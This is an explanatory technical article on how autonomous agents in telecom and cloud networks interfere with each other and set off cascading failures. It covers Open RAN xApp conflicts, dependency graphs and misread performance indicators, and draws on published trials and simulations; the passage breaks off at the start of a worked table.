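# Cascading failures among autonomous agents in network operations

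## Networks run by many agents

A cascading failure is a chain in which one fault or action causes others, so that the total damage exceeds that of the first event. In a power grid, for example, a line trips, its load moves to neighbouring lines, and some of those trip too. Telecommunications networks and cloud platforms (the large pools of computers on which most online services run) can fail in the same way, and software takes many of the actions in the chain. An agent is software that observes a system, decides what to do and does it without a person approving each action. Operators run many agents side by side, each monitoring some measurements and changing some settings, and one agent's changes can affect the measurements that another monitors.

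### What operating a network involves

Every base station, router and server sends measurements and records of events about its own operation, which engineers call telemetry. They condense this data into key performance indicators (KPIs), which are single numbers, such as the share of dropped calls, the delay or the load, that show how well the network is performing. When an indicator crosses a limit or a component stops responding, monitoring software raises an alarm. Staff in a network operations centre then look for the cause and change a parameter, which is any setting that alters how the network behaves, such as the transmission power of a cell (the area that one antenna covers).

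For decades people did most network operations by hand. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a review of automated network control, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) describe experts who watched the network, analysed incidents and applied changes by set procedures, which worked while networks stayed fairly static. There are now too many events for people to handle this way. The Australian operator Telstra processes around 100 million network events a day and has to work out which of them call for action, according to ADAPT's *How Telstra drives network leadership and product innovation with AI-powered resilience*. Cloud teams face a similar problem. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of language models in operations work, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) observe that telemetry, tickets, dashboards and written procedures have grown faster than the teams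 that maintain them, largely because software releases and network policies now change continuously.

### Two control loops

An agent repeatedly measures, decides and acts in a control loop. For example, when a cell site in a mobile network loses power, its measurements stop arriving, and the phones it served either connect to a neighbouring cell with a weaker signal or lose service. An agent confirms that the site is down, picks neighbouring cells whose signal could reach into the gap, and raises their power or tilts their antennas. It then checks how many phones have reconnected and whether the neighbouring cells' own users now have worse service. Their service may well worsen, because a stronger signal also interferes further out and those cells have more phones to carry.

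Optus, another Australian operator, tried such a loop on its live network in Sydney and Brisbane with software from the equipment maker Nokia. Mitchell (2026), in *Optus trials Nokia automation to restore mobile coverage*, reports that during planned outages the loop restored up to 47% of the lost coverage area and up to 50% of the affected connections. Both figures come from the companies and are best cases.

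The simplest loop in a cloud platform is the health check, an automatic test that determines whether a component may receive traffic. A load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers, sends each server a test request every few seconds. If a server fails to answer several in a row, the load balancer redirects its share of traffic to the other servers, an automatic step called failover. Once the server answers again, the load balancer restores its share. The loop can run in seconds without human supervision.

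Bilal and colleagues work through a harder case, in which one of the many small programs that make up an online service becomes too slow just after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes, makes a few queries to logs and measurements to distinguish between possible causes, and proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. Separate checks then test the proposal against the operator's policies. If it passes, the change is applied to a small part of the system first and is automatically reversed if specified conditions are met.

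### Rules, learned controllers and language models

Three kinds of agent run loops like these, and evidence about one kind does not automatically carry over to another.

In fixed-rule automation, people write the rules in advance, such as removing a server if three tests fail. Even when the procedures are long and intricate, an engineer can in principle read the rule that produced an action. A learned controller derives its decisions from data, or from trial and error guided by a reward. Belter and Głąbowski describe how such models were first used in networks to predict traffic or flag anomalies, while people or fixed rules made the final decision. In newer designs, the model's output changes the network directly.

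A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions and call tools. Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back to it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe this cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat, and point out that rule-based automation has a similar loop. The language-model agent is more general, so it can read a ticket, a manual and a log file in one task, but it can also fabricate an answer.

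In the survey by Bilal and colleagues, the evidence is comparatively strong about agents that only read data and diagnose faults. It is much less complete about agents that change configurations or run a closed loop, which matter most for cascades.

Operators use several kinds of agent together. TM Forum (2026), the industry association whose standards many operators follow, says the AI agents in its new architecture work alongside deterministic systems rather than replacing them. A chain of reactions may therefore pass through a language model, a learned controller and a rule that someone wrote fifteen years ago.

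### Open RAN

The radio access network, or RAN, consists of the antennas, radios and control computers that connect phones to a mobile operator's core systems. Traditionally, the equipment vendor supplied its control software, which was closed. Open RAN uses published interfaces instead, so an operator can install control applications from different developers on the same network.

Two controllers host these applications. The near-real-time controller runs xApps, which act within about a second; an xApp might move phones from a crowded cell to an emptier one. The non-real-time controller runs rApps, which work more slowly and set policy, such as which cells to switch off at night to save energy. Both kinds are agents when they act without approval, whether they use fixed rules or learned models.

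This arrangement makes it easy to add agents. Belter and Głąbowski stress that several xApps may work on overlapping areas with different objectives, and that being able to deploy them does not make their decisions compatible. Engineers call it a conflict when the xApps' actions harm an indicator that at least one of them is meant to protect.

### Why operators do not use one agent

A single controller with a view of the whole network would avoid some cascading failures, but networks have developed as separate domains. *Autonomous networks* (Webb and Bushaus, 2024), a TM Forum report sponsored by Nokia and ZTE, lists radio access, fixed access, core, internet routing, optical transport and data centres as separate domains, and describes operators whose IT processes belong to separate teams. Each has its own tools and its own definition of good performance.

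Networks are also divided by vendor and by time scale. Telstra attributes slow fault-finding to suppliers' platforms that cannot exchange data with one another. A decision about a phone's radio link may have to be made within a second, while a plan for the night's energy use can take hours and requires a view of a whole region. It is hard to build one piece of software that does both well.

Operators plan to use many narrow agents. In TM Forum's *Telstra's autonomous network vision is built on ODA*, Shailin Sehgal, who runs Telstra's networks, described one agent for maintenance, one for optimisation and another for resource management. "We are not there yet," he added, because the company still needed an architecture for designing and scaling them. He also wanted to make sure that an agent serving business goals would not override one that runs the network. Webb and Bushaus report that China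 Mobile has put a management layer on top of its five technical domains, which gives it one overall view.

### What counts as a cascade

Three servers share traffic equally, each running at 60% of its capacity. If one fails, the other two take over its share and run at 90%, so the failure doesn't spread. If each had been running at 70%, the remaining two would face a load of 105% of their capacity. They would slow down and begin to fail their health checks, and the load balancer might then remove them as well. Whether the same initial fault becomes a cascade depends on spare capacity and on how the agent, here the load balancer, reacts.

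A large outage is a cascade only if failure spreads from one component to another. A cut cable in one city and a software crash in another on the same evening are independent faults, and repairing one does not fix the other. A power cut that takes down two hundred cell sites is a single fault with widespread effects, but no site has passed its failure on to the next. A useful test for a cascade is whether protecting one component that failed partway through the outage would have spared those that failed later.

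Real events mix these types. In January 2026, a winter storm cut power to more than a million customers in the United States. T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, told an industry conference that the company's automated systems made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep people connected, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. The storm was a single cause with many victims, and the adjustments were a mass reaction by agents, which Saw described as helpful. He gave no figures on side effects.

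### How far operators have gone by 2026

The industry measures its progress on TM Forum's six-level scale, which divides the work into carrying out a change, knowing what is happening, analysing why, deciding what to do, and setting the goal, called the intent. The table follows the grid in Heavy Reading's *Leveling Up with Autonomous Network Operations*.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
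|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | people | people | people | people | people |
| 1, assisted | shared | shared | people | people | people |
| 2, partial | software | shared | shared | people | people |
| 3, conditional | software | software | shared | shared | people |
| 4, high | software | software | software | software | shared |
| 5, full | software | software | software | software | software |

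The scale of network autonomy is less detailed than actual practice. Webb and Bushaus define a Level 2 network as one that runs closed loops for specific units under fixed rules. At Level 3, the policies can change with conditions, and at Level 4, the software uses predictive models to manage more complicated situations across domains. Agents that can react to one another are therefore present well below the top of the scale.

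TM Forum's report of March 2026 places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% the year before, a difference of only two or three answers in a sample of that size. Fierce Network adds that TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective, and that a study by the consultancy Accenture put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. The two results are hard to reconcile if both used the same scale. One possible explanation comes from executives at Blue Planet, a vendor of automation software, who said in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) that operators overstate their level in public and that one very large North American carrier had privately admitted to being between Levels 1 and 2. Their account calls for some caution because Blue Planet sells software meant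 to raise those levels.

Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) says that Level 4 is assessed for one type of work in one domain, such as fault management in the radio network, so claims of Level 4 usually cover much less than a whole network. By June 2026 TM Forum had issued 40 validations to 17 operators. One went to Australia's NBN Co for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. The Ericsson system predicts the degradation, finds the cause, applies a fix and can reverse it, with no person involved in the standard workflow. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* reports that the Malaysian operator DNB received validation for three of five categories of radio fault, which DNB says make up 98% of its daily incidents.

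Telstra's self-healing trial went further into live infrastructure. On 2 March, Telstra (2026) announced that software had detected an unplanned outage in its live telco cloud, the data centres that run network functions as programs, and had moved critical applications to healthy hardware in minutes instead of hours. The system combined products from Red Hat, Dell and Cisco. It used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to tools and data, which suggests that it included language-model agents. How much these agents decided is less clear, because Telstra also mentions recommendations to staff. Telstra calls the work a proof of concept and does not report the number of attempts or failures. One successful repair cannot show that a fully autonomous network is achievable, although Red Hat, which has a commercial interest, presents it as proof. The trial also leaves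 open how other agents would respond when applications suddenly move.

Lam (2026), in *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS*, finds that many operators cannot move AI automation from controlled settings, where it looks compelling, into live production.

Even at Level 4, people still set the goals and handle exceptions. Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling. Most advice on riskier changes comes from vendors. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* recommends approval thresholds in higher-risk domains, so that staff can review a proposal before it reaches the live network. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, Nokia's Oguz Sunay would keep human judgement for governance and approvals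 and leave routine decisions to the agents. Samsung's Arjun Nanjundappa suggests confining an agent to narrow actions, such as restarting one network function, to contain the effects of a bad step. However, even a permitted restart can change measurements that other agents monitor.

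## How one agent's action reaches another

A coupling is any path by which one agent's action changes what another agent observes or can do. For example, a restart by one agent can alter another agent's measurements.

### Paths of influence

One agent affects another most directly when both set the same parameter. If each agent sends an absolute value, the later value replaces the earlier one. If they send relative changes, the changes add up, so a request to raise transmission power by one decibel and a request to lower it by one decibel cancel out. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, point out that an agent acting every tenth of a second will prevail over one acting every five seconds, while two agents acting at the same interval can make the setting swing back and forth.

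Two agents can also change different parameters that move the same indicator. The border between two cells depends on the tilt of their antennas and on the handover offset, a correction the network applies to measured signal strength before moving a phone from one cell to another. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) describes an example in which one application changes the offset to balance load while another changes the tilt to increase capacity, so both move the border.

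Agents that have nothing else in common can still affect each other through a scarce resource they share. A base station divides its radio channel into physical resource blocks, small portions of frequency and time that it assigns to phones. If an agent reserves ten more of a channel's 50 blocks for video, ten fewer remain for other traffic. In a data centre, the scarce resource is server capacity. When one server fails, the others take on its load, and every agent that monitors them receives the new load figures.

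Agents can also send each other messages. In Open RAN, the slower controller passes policies and background information to the faster one. Some researchers also train xApps to share their intended actions. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* that this approach assumes vendors cooperate during development, which may be unrealistic in a commercial network.

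Agents mostly affect each other through the network they share, without exchanging messages. When an xApp sends a command to a base station, radio conditions change, phones move to other cells or their connections slow down, and every application that subscribes to the next measurement report receives the result. The report gives the new load or signal strength but doesn't identify the agent that caused the change, so the receiving agent can easily draw the wrong conclusion. The effect may also be delayed. A small power adjustment might cause handovers to fail seconds later, according to *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026).

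### The graph of agents, parameters and indicators

Researchers draw these paths as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Sharma and colleagues use three sets of points: the agents, the parameters and the KPIs. Their arrows have three meanings:

- *a → p*: agent *a* sets parameter *p*.
- *p → k*: changing parameter *p* changes indicator *k*.
- *p → q*: changing parameter *p* changes another parameter, *q*.

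Certain patterns of arrows reveal a possible conflict between agents *a* and *b*. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, a study named after its tool for testing applications before deployment, define three of them:

| Pattern | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *a → p* and *b → p* | direct conflict | both agents set how many resource blocks video traffic gets |
| *a → p → k* and *b → q → k* | KPI conflict | one agent cuts power, the other changes block allocation, and both affect throughput |
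| *a → p → q* and *b → q* | parameter conflict | one agent switches off a base station whose power the other is setting |

An arrow shows only that an influence is possible. When few people use the network, an agent that maximises throughput and one that saves energy will make similar choices, because neither has a reason to allocate many blocks. They may conflict badly in the evening, when more people are using it.

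None of these arrows leads back to an agent, so following a reaction requires another arrow, *k → b*, meaning that agent *b* reads indicator *k*. Wadud and colleagues' conflict manager stores similar information in a table that links each KPI to the agents responsible for it. With the extra arrows, a path can run from one agent through a parameter and an indicator to a second agent, and then on through whatever the second agent changes.

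The full graph is large. Wadud and colleagues estimate that each cell has more than 2,000 adjustable parameters, and that 20 agents sharing five parameters produce about 10,000 combinations to check in every control interval. Their count includes each pair of agents twice, but even half as many checks is a lot for a controller that may have to act within a second.

A graph learned from data can lack an arrow that exists in the network. Sharma and colleagues tried to infer the arrows from a MATLAB simulation of one base station and one user, in which they varied four parameters at random over 1,000 runs. Bandwidth seemed to have almost no influence on throughput, although more bandwidth normally allows more throughput. The researchers' explanation is that the much stronger effect of transmission power masked the effect of bandwidth.

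### A coverage agent, an energy agent and a load balancer

Suppose cell A is crowded and the neighbouring cell B is quiet. A coverage agent and an energy-saving agent can both set B's transmission power, a pairing that researchers often use as a test case, as in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026). A load-balancing agent sets the handover offset between the two cells. The graph has these arrows:

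- coverage agent → power of B
- energy agent → power of B
- load balancer → handover offset
- power of B → signal strength in B, energy use, and the load on A and B
- handover offset → the load on A and B
- load on A and B → load balancer

In a case described by Wadud and colleagues, the load balancer detects high load on cell A and changes the offset so that phones near the border move to cell B sooner. Meanwhile, the energy agent lowers B's power. The phones that move get a weak signal in B, and some handovers fail. Each agent responds sensibly to its own indicator, but Wadud and colleagues note that the energy agent has no information about the load balancer's attempt to move users.

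The coverage agent may then raise B's power again because the signal at the edge is too weak, which puts it in direct conflict with the energy agent. Each change in power also shifts the load that the load balancer reads, so the conflict affects the load balancer even though it does not control power.

### Disagreement over "indirect" and "implicit"

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the Open RAN specifications, divides conflicts into direct, indirect and implicit. A conflict is direct when applications set the same parameter, and there is little dispute about this class. The other two are vaguer. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the specification as calling a conflict indirect when the parameters influence the same area of the network, and implicit when the decisions clash "in non-obvious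 ways". Wadud and colleagues say the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts is hard to understand.

Researchers have supplied their own definitions, which give different answers for the energy agent and the load balancer in the example.

| Definition | Indirect | Implicit | Energy agent and load balancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brach del Prever and colleagues, 2024 | different parameters, with an observable dependency | different parameters, with a dependency that cannot be observed | depends on what the operator can observe |
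| Sharma and colleagues | different parameters affect the same KPI | one agent's parameter alters another agent's parameter | indirect, because power and offset both affect load |
| Cinemre and colleagues | agents use different parameters to optimise the same KPI | agents optimise different KPIs but affect each other | implicit, because one optimises energy and the other load |
| Wadud and colleagues | one agent's parameter affects a KPI that another agent manages | the parameter has no explicit link to the affected KPI | implicit, in their own example |

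Some of these definitions classify a conflict by how the arrows run, and others by whether the operator knows the arrows exist. Under the second kind of definition, a conflict changes class as soon as someone measures the hidden link. In the 2024 study, Brach del Prever and colleagues therefore treat indirect and implicit conflicts together and sort them by their arrows.

The labels can even reverse from one paper to another. When one agent switches off a radio, its transmission power falls to zero whatever another agent requests. Brach del Prever and colleagues (2026) give this as an example of an indirect conflict because the dependency is visible. Under the definition by Sharma and colleagues, it would be implicit if the two agents pursue different KPIs, because one parameter alters the other. Operators therefore learn little from a vendor's claim to detect indirect conflicts until the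 vendor defines the term, and counts of each class from different papers are not comparable. For studying cascades, the definitions based on knowledge are probably more useful, since operators cannot set limits on a link they do not know about.

### A test with real phones

Sultana and colleagues measured a direct conflict over the air at a Virginia Tech test centre near Washington. They used one base station built from a software-defined radio, three Samsung phones and two network slices, which are shares of the network set aside for particular users. Slice A served priority users and slice B served everyone else.

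Two xApps used fixed formulas to set each slice's quota of resource blocks every ten seconds. The first split the blocks equally. The second favoured slice A by averaging the share of phones connected to A with an equal share. With one phone on each slice, both xApps gave A 50% of the blocks. After a third phone joined slice A, the second xApp gave A the average of two thirds and one half, about 58%, while the first still gave it 50%.

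This modest difference was enough to make the service erratic. The researchers ran the test ten times with both xApps in control and ten times with a conflict manager that rejected the equal-split xApp's decisions whenever the two clashed. They measured downlink throughput, the rate at which phones receive data:

| | Average throughput | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict left alone | 14.163 Mbit/s | 2.964 Mbit/s |
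| Conflict managed | 15.053 Mbit/s | 0.649 Mbit/s |

Managing the conflict reduced the variation by 78%, and the least steady managed run was steadier than any unmanaged one. The evidence for a loss of average speed is much weaker. The averages differed by about 6%, but runs within each group differed by far more, so chance could explain the gap.

In one unmanaged run, the throughput of the phone on slice B repeatedly changed by a factor of more than two. The disagreement over quotas explains only part of this swing, because the formulas moved the slice's quota only between about 42% and 50%, which alone would change the phone's rate by about a fifth.

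### Losses on an emulated network

In 2024, Brach del Prever and colleagues tested pairs of xApps on Colosseum, a large laboratory emulator. It uses real radios, but cables connect them and computers simulate the effects of distance, buildings and movement. The tests used one base station with six users, in a setting modelled on part of Rome.

One xApp allocated many resource blocks to mobile broadband to increase throughput, and another allocated few to save energy. On its own, the throughput xApp delivered a median of about 4 Mbit/s. When both ran together, neither met its goal, because throughput fell by roughly half and the network used more blocks than it did under the energy-saving xApp alone.

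These xApps were simple stand-ins that drew a new allocation at random around a fixed average every quarter of a second. Neither reacted to the other, so the loss came only from two programs overwriting one parameter. The headline figure for the loss is also uncertain. Elsewhere the study reports a 31.8% reduction in throughput for what it identifies as the same pair, perhaps because the baseline or the averaging differs. Two xApps with similar allocations reduced throughput by 16.4%.

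The researchers also kept one xApp running for eight minutes and switched on a different second xApp every two minutes. The more the two xApps' usual allocations differed, the more the number of assigned blocks oscillated.

Whether a conflict does damage depends on which performance indicator is used. The xApp that reduced mobile broadband throughput by 16.4% also gave about 51% more resource blocks to the slice for urgent, low-delay traffic. That slice's queue of waiting data shrank by about 84%, so an agent responsible for delay would have recorded an improvement.

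### Results from simulated networks

Larger networks have so far been studied mainly in simulation. In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) simulated 13 base stations and 117 devices, with four xApps making decisions every half second. They studied the conflict between a coverage xApp and an energy-saving xApp over transmission power, and compared no conflict management with a method that intervenes only when a predicted signal is too weak or stays uncertain for too long.

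With no management, throughput was 68.40 Mbit/s, about 15% below the 80.15 Mbit/s that the method achieved. Signal strength was below the required level at 92.8% of decision points, compared with 58.2% under the method. The unmanaged network also used slightly more energy, even though nothing restrained the energy-saving xApp. The shortfalls that remained under the method suggest that much of the weak signal had causes other than the conflict. In 30 cases, even blocking every request to lower the power would not have met the requirement.

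Conflicts can also arise between agents that share a goal. Cinemre and colleagues trained two controllers in a Python simulation with four radio units and 16 users. One set transmission power and the other allocated resource blocks, and both tried to maximise the total data transmitted. During training, each worked with an equal division of the resource the other would later control.

The power controller and the block controller had each been trained without the other. Running them together reduced performance by 5% when traffic was light and users moved slowly, and by 16% when traffic was heavy and users moved fast. The power controller sometimes assigned power to blocks that no user had, and the block controller gave many blocks to a user who received little power.

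Intervening is worthwhile for only some conflicts. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a method that weighed the expected benefit of intervening against its cost. In simulation, it acted on only 19.8% of the conflicts it detected. The signal-based method in the same group's other study acted on 70%. The two figures come from different simulations and criteria, so neither gives a general rate of harmful conflicts.

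### Predicting the damage

Testing every combination of agents at every speed would take too long. Brach del Prever and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the combined effect from recordings of each agent running alone. They again used Colosseum, with one base station and three users. An energy-saving xApp lowered the number of resource blocks in steps of three, and a throughput xApp raised it in the same steps.

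The researchers compared the distributions of values that the two xApps produced, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It was 0.99 for resource blocks, so the xApps almost never chose similar allocations, but only 0.34 for throughput and 0.13 for the amount of data waiting to be sent. Radio and traffic conditions softened the effect of the conflict, and the busiest user requested only 2 Mbit/s. The study does not give a percentage for loss of service.

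To predict what happens when both run, the method averages the two recorded distributions and gives more weight to the agent that acts more often. If *τ* is the time between an agent's actions, its weight is

*w*ᵢ = (1/*τ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/*τ*ⱼ).

If one xApp acts every two seconds and another acts every ten, the first gets five sixths of the weight. When two agents act at the same interval but one acts just after the other, the weights have to reflect how long each setting stays in force. A setting that lasts 800 milliseconds of every second counts four times as much as one that lasts 200.

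The predictions for throughput were close, with distances of 0.08 to 0.17 between the predicted and measured distributions in three timing arrangements. The predictions for resource blocks were less accurate. The worst, with a distance of 0.45, came from the arrangement in which the energy-saving xApp acted every two seconds and the throughput xApp every ten. The energy-saving xApp always left enough blocks to satisfy users' requests and changed the allocation only in small steps, so the network reached very low allocations less often than the average predicted.

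The method assumes that an agent makes much the same decisions alongside other agents as it does alone. Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy may fall when feedback between applications is strong. Recordings of agents running separately are therefore least reliable where one agent's action changes the measurements another agent uses to make its next decision.

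## How agents misread performance indicators

A performance indicator does not show its cause, so an agent infers one from its rules or training. For example, it may take high delay to mean a faulty server, or low load to mean few customers. If the real cause is something else, the agent can take the wrong action even when the measurement is accurate.

In a guest article for VentureBeat, Sayali Patil, an engineer who built automation systems at Cisco and Splunk, describes an agent that detected long delays in an online service and restarted its servers. The delays were real, but three other services were handling peak traffic, their shared connection pool was already 87% full, and a database they depended on was rebuilding an index. The restart set off a rush of requests to the recovering servers, and the trouble spread. Patil doesn't name a company, give a date or specify the type of agent,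 so the account is an illustration rather than a documented incident.

### Changes made by another agent

Suppose agent A changes parameter *p* by Δ*p* while agent B changes parameter *q* by Δ*q*. If each effect is proportional to the change, an indicator *K* moves by

Δ*K* = *a*Δ*p* + *b*Δ*q*,

where *a* and *b* are the effects of one unit of each parameter. Let A's change raise the indicator by 2 and B's lower it by 5.

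| Step | A's contribution | B's contribution | *K* compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents act | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| A reverses its change | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Agent A's action raises an indicator by 2 while agent B's lowers it by 5. A measures a fall of 3 just after its own action, attributes the fall to that action and reverses it, which leaves the indicator 5 below its starting point. If B had reversed its action instead, the indicator would have ended up 2 above. A can also make the opposite error. If its action lowers the indicator by 2 while B's raises it by 5, A measures a gain of 3 and may repeat a harmful change.

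A knows Δ*p* and Δ*K*, but it cannot work out *a*, *b* and Δ*q* from the single equation Δ*K* = *a*Δ*p* + *b*Δ*q*. If Δ*K* is −3 and earlier tests have established that *a*Δ*p* is +2, A can infer that something else lowered *K* by 5. A can also estimate B's effect if it learns from B how far *q* moved and from past data how strongly *q* affects *K*. If A learns only that B has acted, it still cannot tell how much B's action affected *K*, but it has a good reason to wait before reversing its own change.

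When A undoes its change, the indicator drops by another 2. If nothing else changed in the meantime, this drop shows that A's change had been helping. An agent that only compares each reading with a target doesn't use this information.

In real networks, several factors can move an indicator at once. In *Detecting Control and Response Events for AI-Enabled Radio Access Networks*, Djidjev and Kaminski (2026) model each indicator's movement as the sum of the effects of all the parameters that changed, plus outside variation, such as a change in traffic. The outside variation can cancel the effect of a successful correction. An agent would then measure no improvement and might apply the correction again.

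A single fault can also move several indicators together. Hossain and Aljoby (2026), in *Untangling Co-Drift*, studied three linked services that collect telemetry, analyse it and handle requests. In their example, the analysis service runs short of processor time, so telemetry queues up and requests slow down. An agent responsible for the request service would detect a real slowdown, but the fault causing it would be in the analysis service.

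Hossain and Aljoby trained a classifier to identify the service where a fault began. It was right in 89.7% of cases on synthetic data, 66.8% on a small microservice application, and 89.0% on an emulated network. These results probably overstate the classifier's accuracy in practice, because the researchers injected the faults themselves and could label every training example with its true cause. In the application and the emulated network, the classifier also raised about eight false alarms a day, although the researchers had tuned it for a limit of three.

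### Old data and temporary dips

Many indicators are averages over a period, so they still reflect a problem after it has ended. Suppose an agent monitors the average delay over the past minute and acts whenever it exceeds 150 milliseconds. The delay has been 200 milliseconds, and the agent's fix cuts it to 80. Fifteen seconds later the average is still 170, because three quarters of the data predate the fix, so the agent acts again.

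Readings can also arrive late. The telemetry queue in Hossain and Aljoby's example grows when the analysis service is overloaded, so the agents' data may be oldest when the system is in most trouble.

When effects are slow to appear, the latest change is unlikely to be the cause. Wadud and colleagues designed a conflict manager that responds to a breached limit by looking up the parameter that an xApp changed most recently. If a power adjustment causes handovers to fail seconds later, an xApp that acts several times a second could have made a dozen harmless changes in between.

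A learned controller may interpret fresh measurements with an outdated model. *RANPilot* (2026) examines models that predict throughput in mobile networks and finds that their predictions lag behind the actual values after an operator reconfigures the network. Retraining takes a long time because the network must first produce enough data under the new settings.

Agents also mistake temporary dips for lasting faults. Some mobile networks run a fixed-rule program that monitors cells after each configuration change and reverses the change if performance falls. But the functions that tune antennas often work in several steps and may make service worse before they improve it. *An Adaptive Observation Window for Verifying Configuration Changes in Self-Organizing Networks* (Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa, 2016) explains that a short observation period leads the program to undo good changes halfway through.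 A longer period includes more changes by other functions, which makes it harder to tell which change caused the drop in performance.

They simulated a network of 32 cells and 1,500 users, and gave nine cells outdated antenna settings for the tuning functions to correct. Two existing verification methods kept interrupting the work. In the two areas that needed most correction, performance fluctuated for all twelve rounds, each equal to 100 minutes, and never returned to the expected level. The researchers' own method smooths the measurements:

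*τ*ₜ = *αχ*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*τ*ₜ₋₁.

Here *χ*ₜ is the latest deviation from expected performance, *τ*ₜ is the smoothed value the program uses to decide whether to step in, and *α* is the weight given to the latest deviation. The weight was 0.2 for small deviations and 0.8 for very large ones, so the smoothed value changed little after a minor dip but almost immediately after a severe one. With this method, the program left the tuning functions alone after the fourth round, and the network performed best.

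Smoothing does not show which change caused a lasting fault. In an example from Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa, performance worsens in cells 2 and 4 after changes in cells 1, 3 and 5, which surround them. Any of the three changes could be responsible, and reversing all of them might undo two good ones.

### Averages and missing data

An average can hide a serious local fault. Operators often try new software on a small share of traffic, called a canary, before they install it everywhere. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a new version that fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which an agent could easily dismiss as normal variation. Measuring each version's error rate separately makes the fault obvious. The same applies to a single cell in a city or one group of customers, although smaller groups give noisier figures.

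Statistical scores can also obscure the size of a fault. Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa convert each reading to a z-score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations. In their worked example, six past samples of a cell's handover success rate are all above 99%, and the new reading is 90.2%. The new reading's z-score is −2.26, but it would have been only −2.27 if every handover had failed, because the calculation includes the new reading in both the mean and the standard deviation. A longer history removes most of this problem, but an agent with only a few samples could not tell from the z-score whether some or all of the handovers were failing.

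Agents can also misread missing data. A cell's measurements may stop arriving only because the reporting link has failed. If the collecting software fills the gap with zeros, an energy-saving agent may treat the cell as unused and switch it off. If the software instead treats the gap as a cell failure, a repair agent may restart a cell that is serving customers normally.

Parts of a network can also be silent because they were switched off deliberately. *An experimental system for verifying topology changes in mobile communication networks* (2017) notes that automatic checks of configuration changes work poorly when energy-saving features keep switching parts of the network on and off.

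A faulty cell may report figures that look normal for a quiet hour. If phones cannot connect to the cell, its load and its number of dropped calls are both low. Engineers call a cell "sleeping" when its service has degraded or stopped but, according to *Sequence-based Detection of Sleeping Cell Failures in Mobile Networks* (2015), ordinary monitoring can hardly detect the breakdown within a reasonable time.

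Conflict detection can make the same mistake with its own logs. Wadud and colleagues describe a fixed-rule procedure that classifies conflicts from log entries. When an entry lacks the breached indicator, the agent or the changed parameter, the procedure labels it "No Conflict", so an incomplete record counts as evidence that the agents are working well together. A separate label for unknown cases would avoid this.

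### Health checks and misleading improvements

A health check tests whether a component can answer one particular request, so the result may be a poor measure of the service customers receive. Suppose a web server has lost its connection to the customer database. If the check requests a fixed page, the server passes and keeps receiving customer requests it cannot fulfil. If the check also queries the database, a brief database slowdown can make every server fail at once, and if a load balancer then removes them all, the slow service becomes unavailable. In the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, health checks failed for servers that were working.

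Some indicators improve while service gets worse. Dropped calls are a simple case, because only a call that has connected can drop. With invented figures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Call attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Calls connected | 1,000 | 600 |
| Calls dropped | 20 | 6 |
| Drop rate | 2% | 1% |

If the dropped-call rate halved but 400 people could not make a call, an agent responsible for that rate would record a success and might keep the setting that caused the failures. Response time has a similar weakness. A broken server may return an error in five milliseconds, while a working one takes 200 milliseconds to produce a page. An agent that favours fast servers therefore sends more traffic to the broken one, and the average response time falls.

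The choice of indicator matters even when nothing is broken. In the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, each extra megahertz of bandwidth slightly lowered spectral efficiency, the amount of data carried per unit of bandwidth. An agent that maximises this ratio has a reason to use less bandwidth, although a busy network usually needs more.

Google's guide recommends indicators that reflect problems users would notice, such as failed or slow requests. Even these can be ambiguous. A "not found" error may mean that someone has shared a wrong address, or that the server has stopped delivering a page that exists. The guide suggests leaving such errors out of the comparison and testing the server by requesting a known page from outside.

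### Three agents over four rounds

These errors can follow one another. Suppose three fixed-rule agents manage cells A and B, which have equal capacity. The energy-saving agent lowers B's power when B's load is below 40%, but acts only every third round. The load balancer moves phones from A to B sooner when A's load exceeds 75%. The handover tuner makes phones wait longer before changing cells when more than 5% of handovers fail. All figures are invented, and the last three columns give the values after each action.

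| Round | Agent and reading | Assumed cause | Action | Load on A | Load on B | Failed handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 70% | 35% | 1% |
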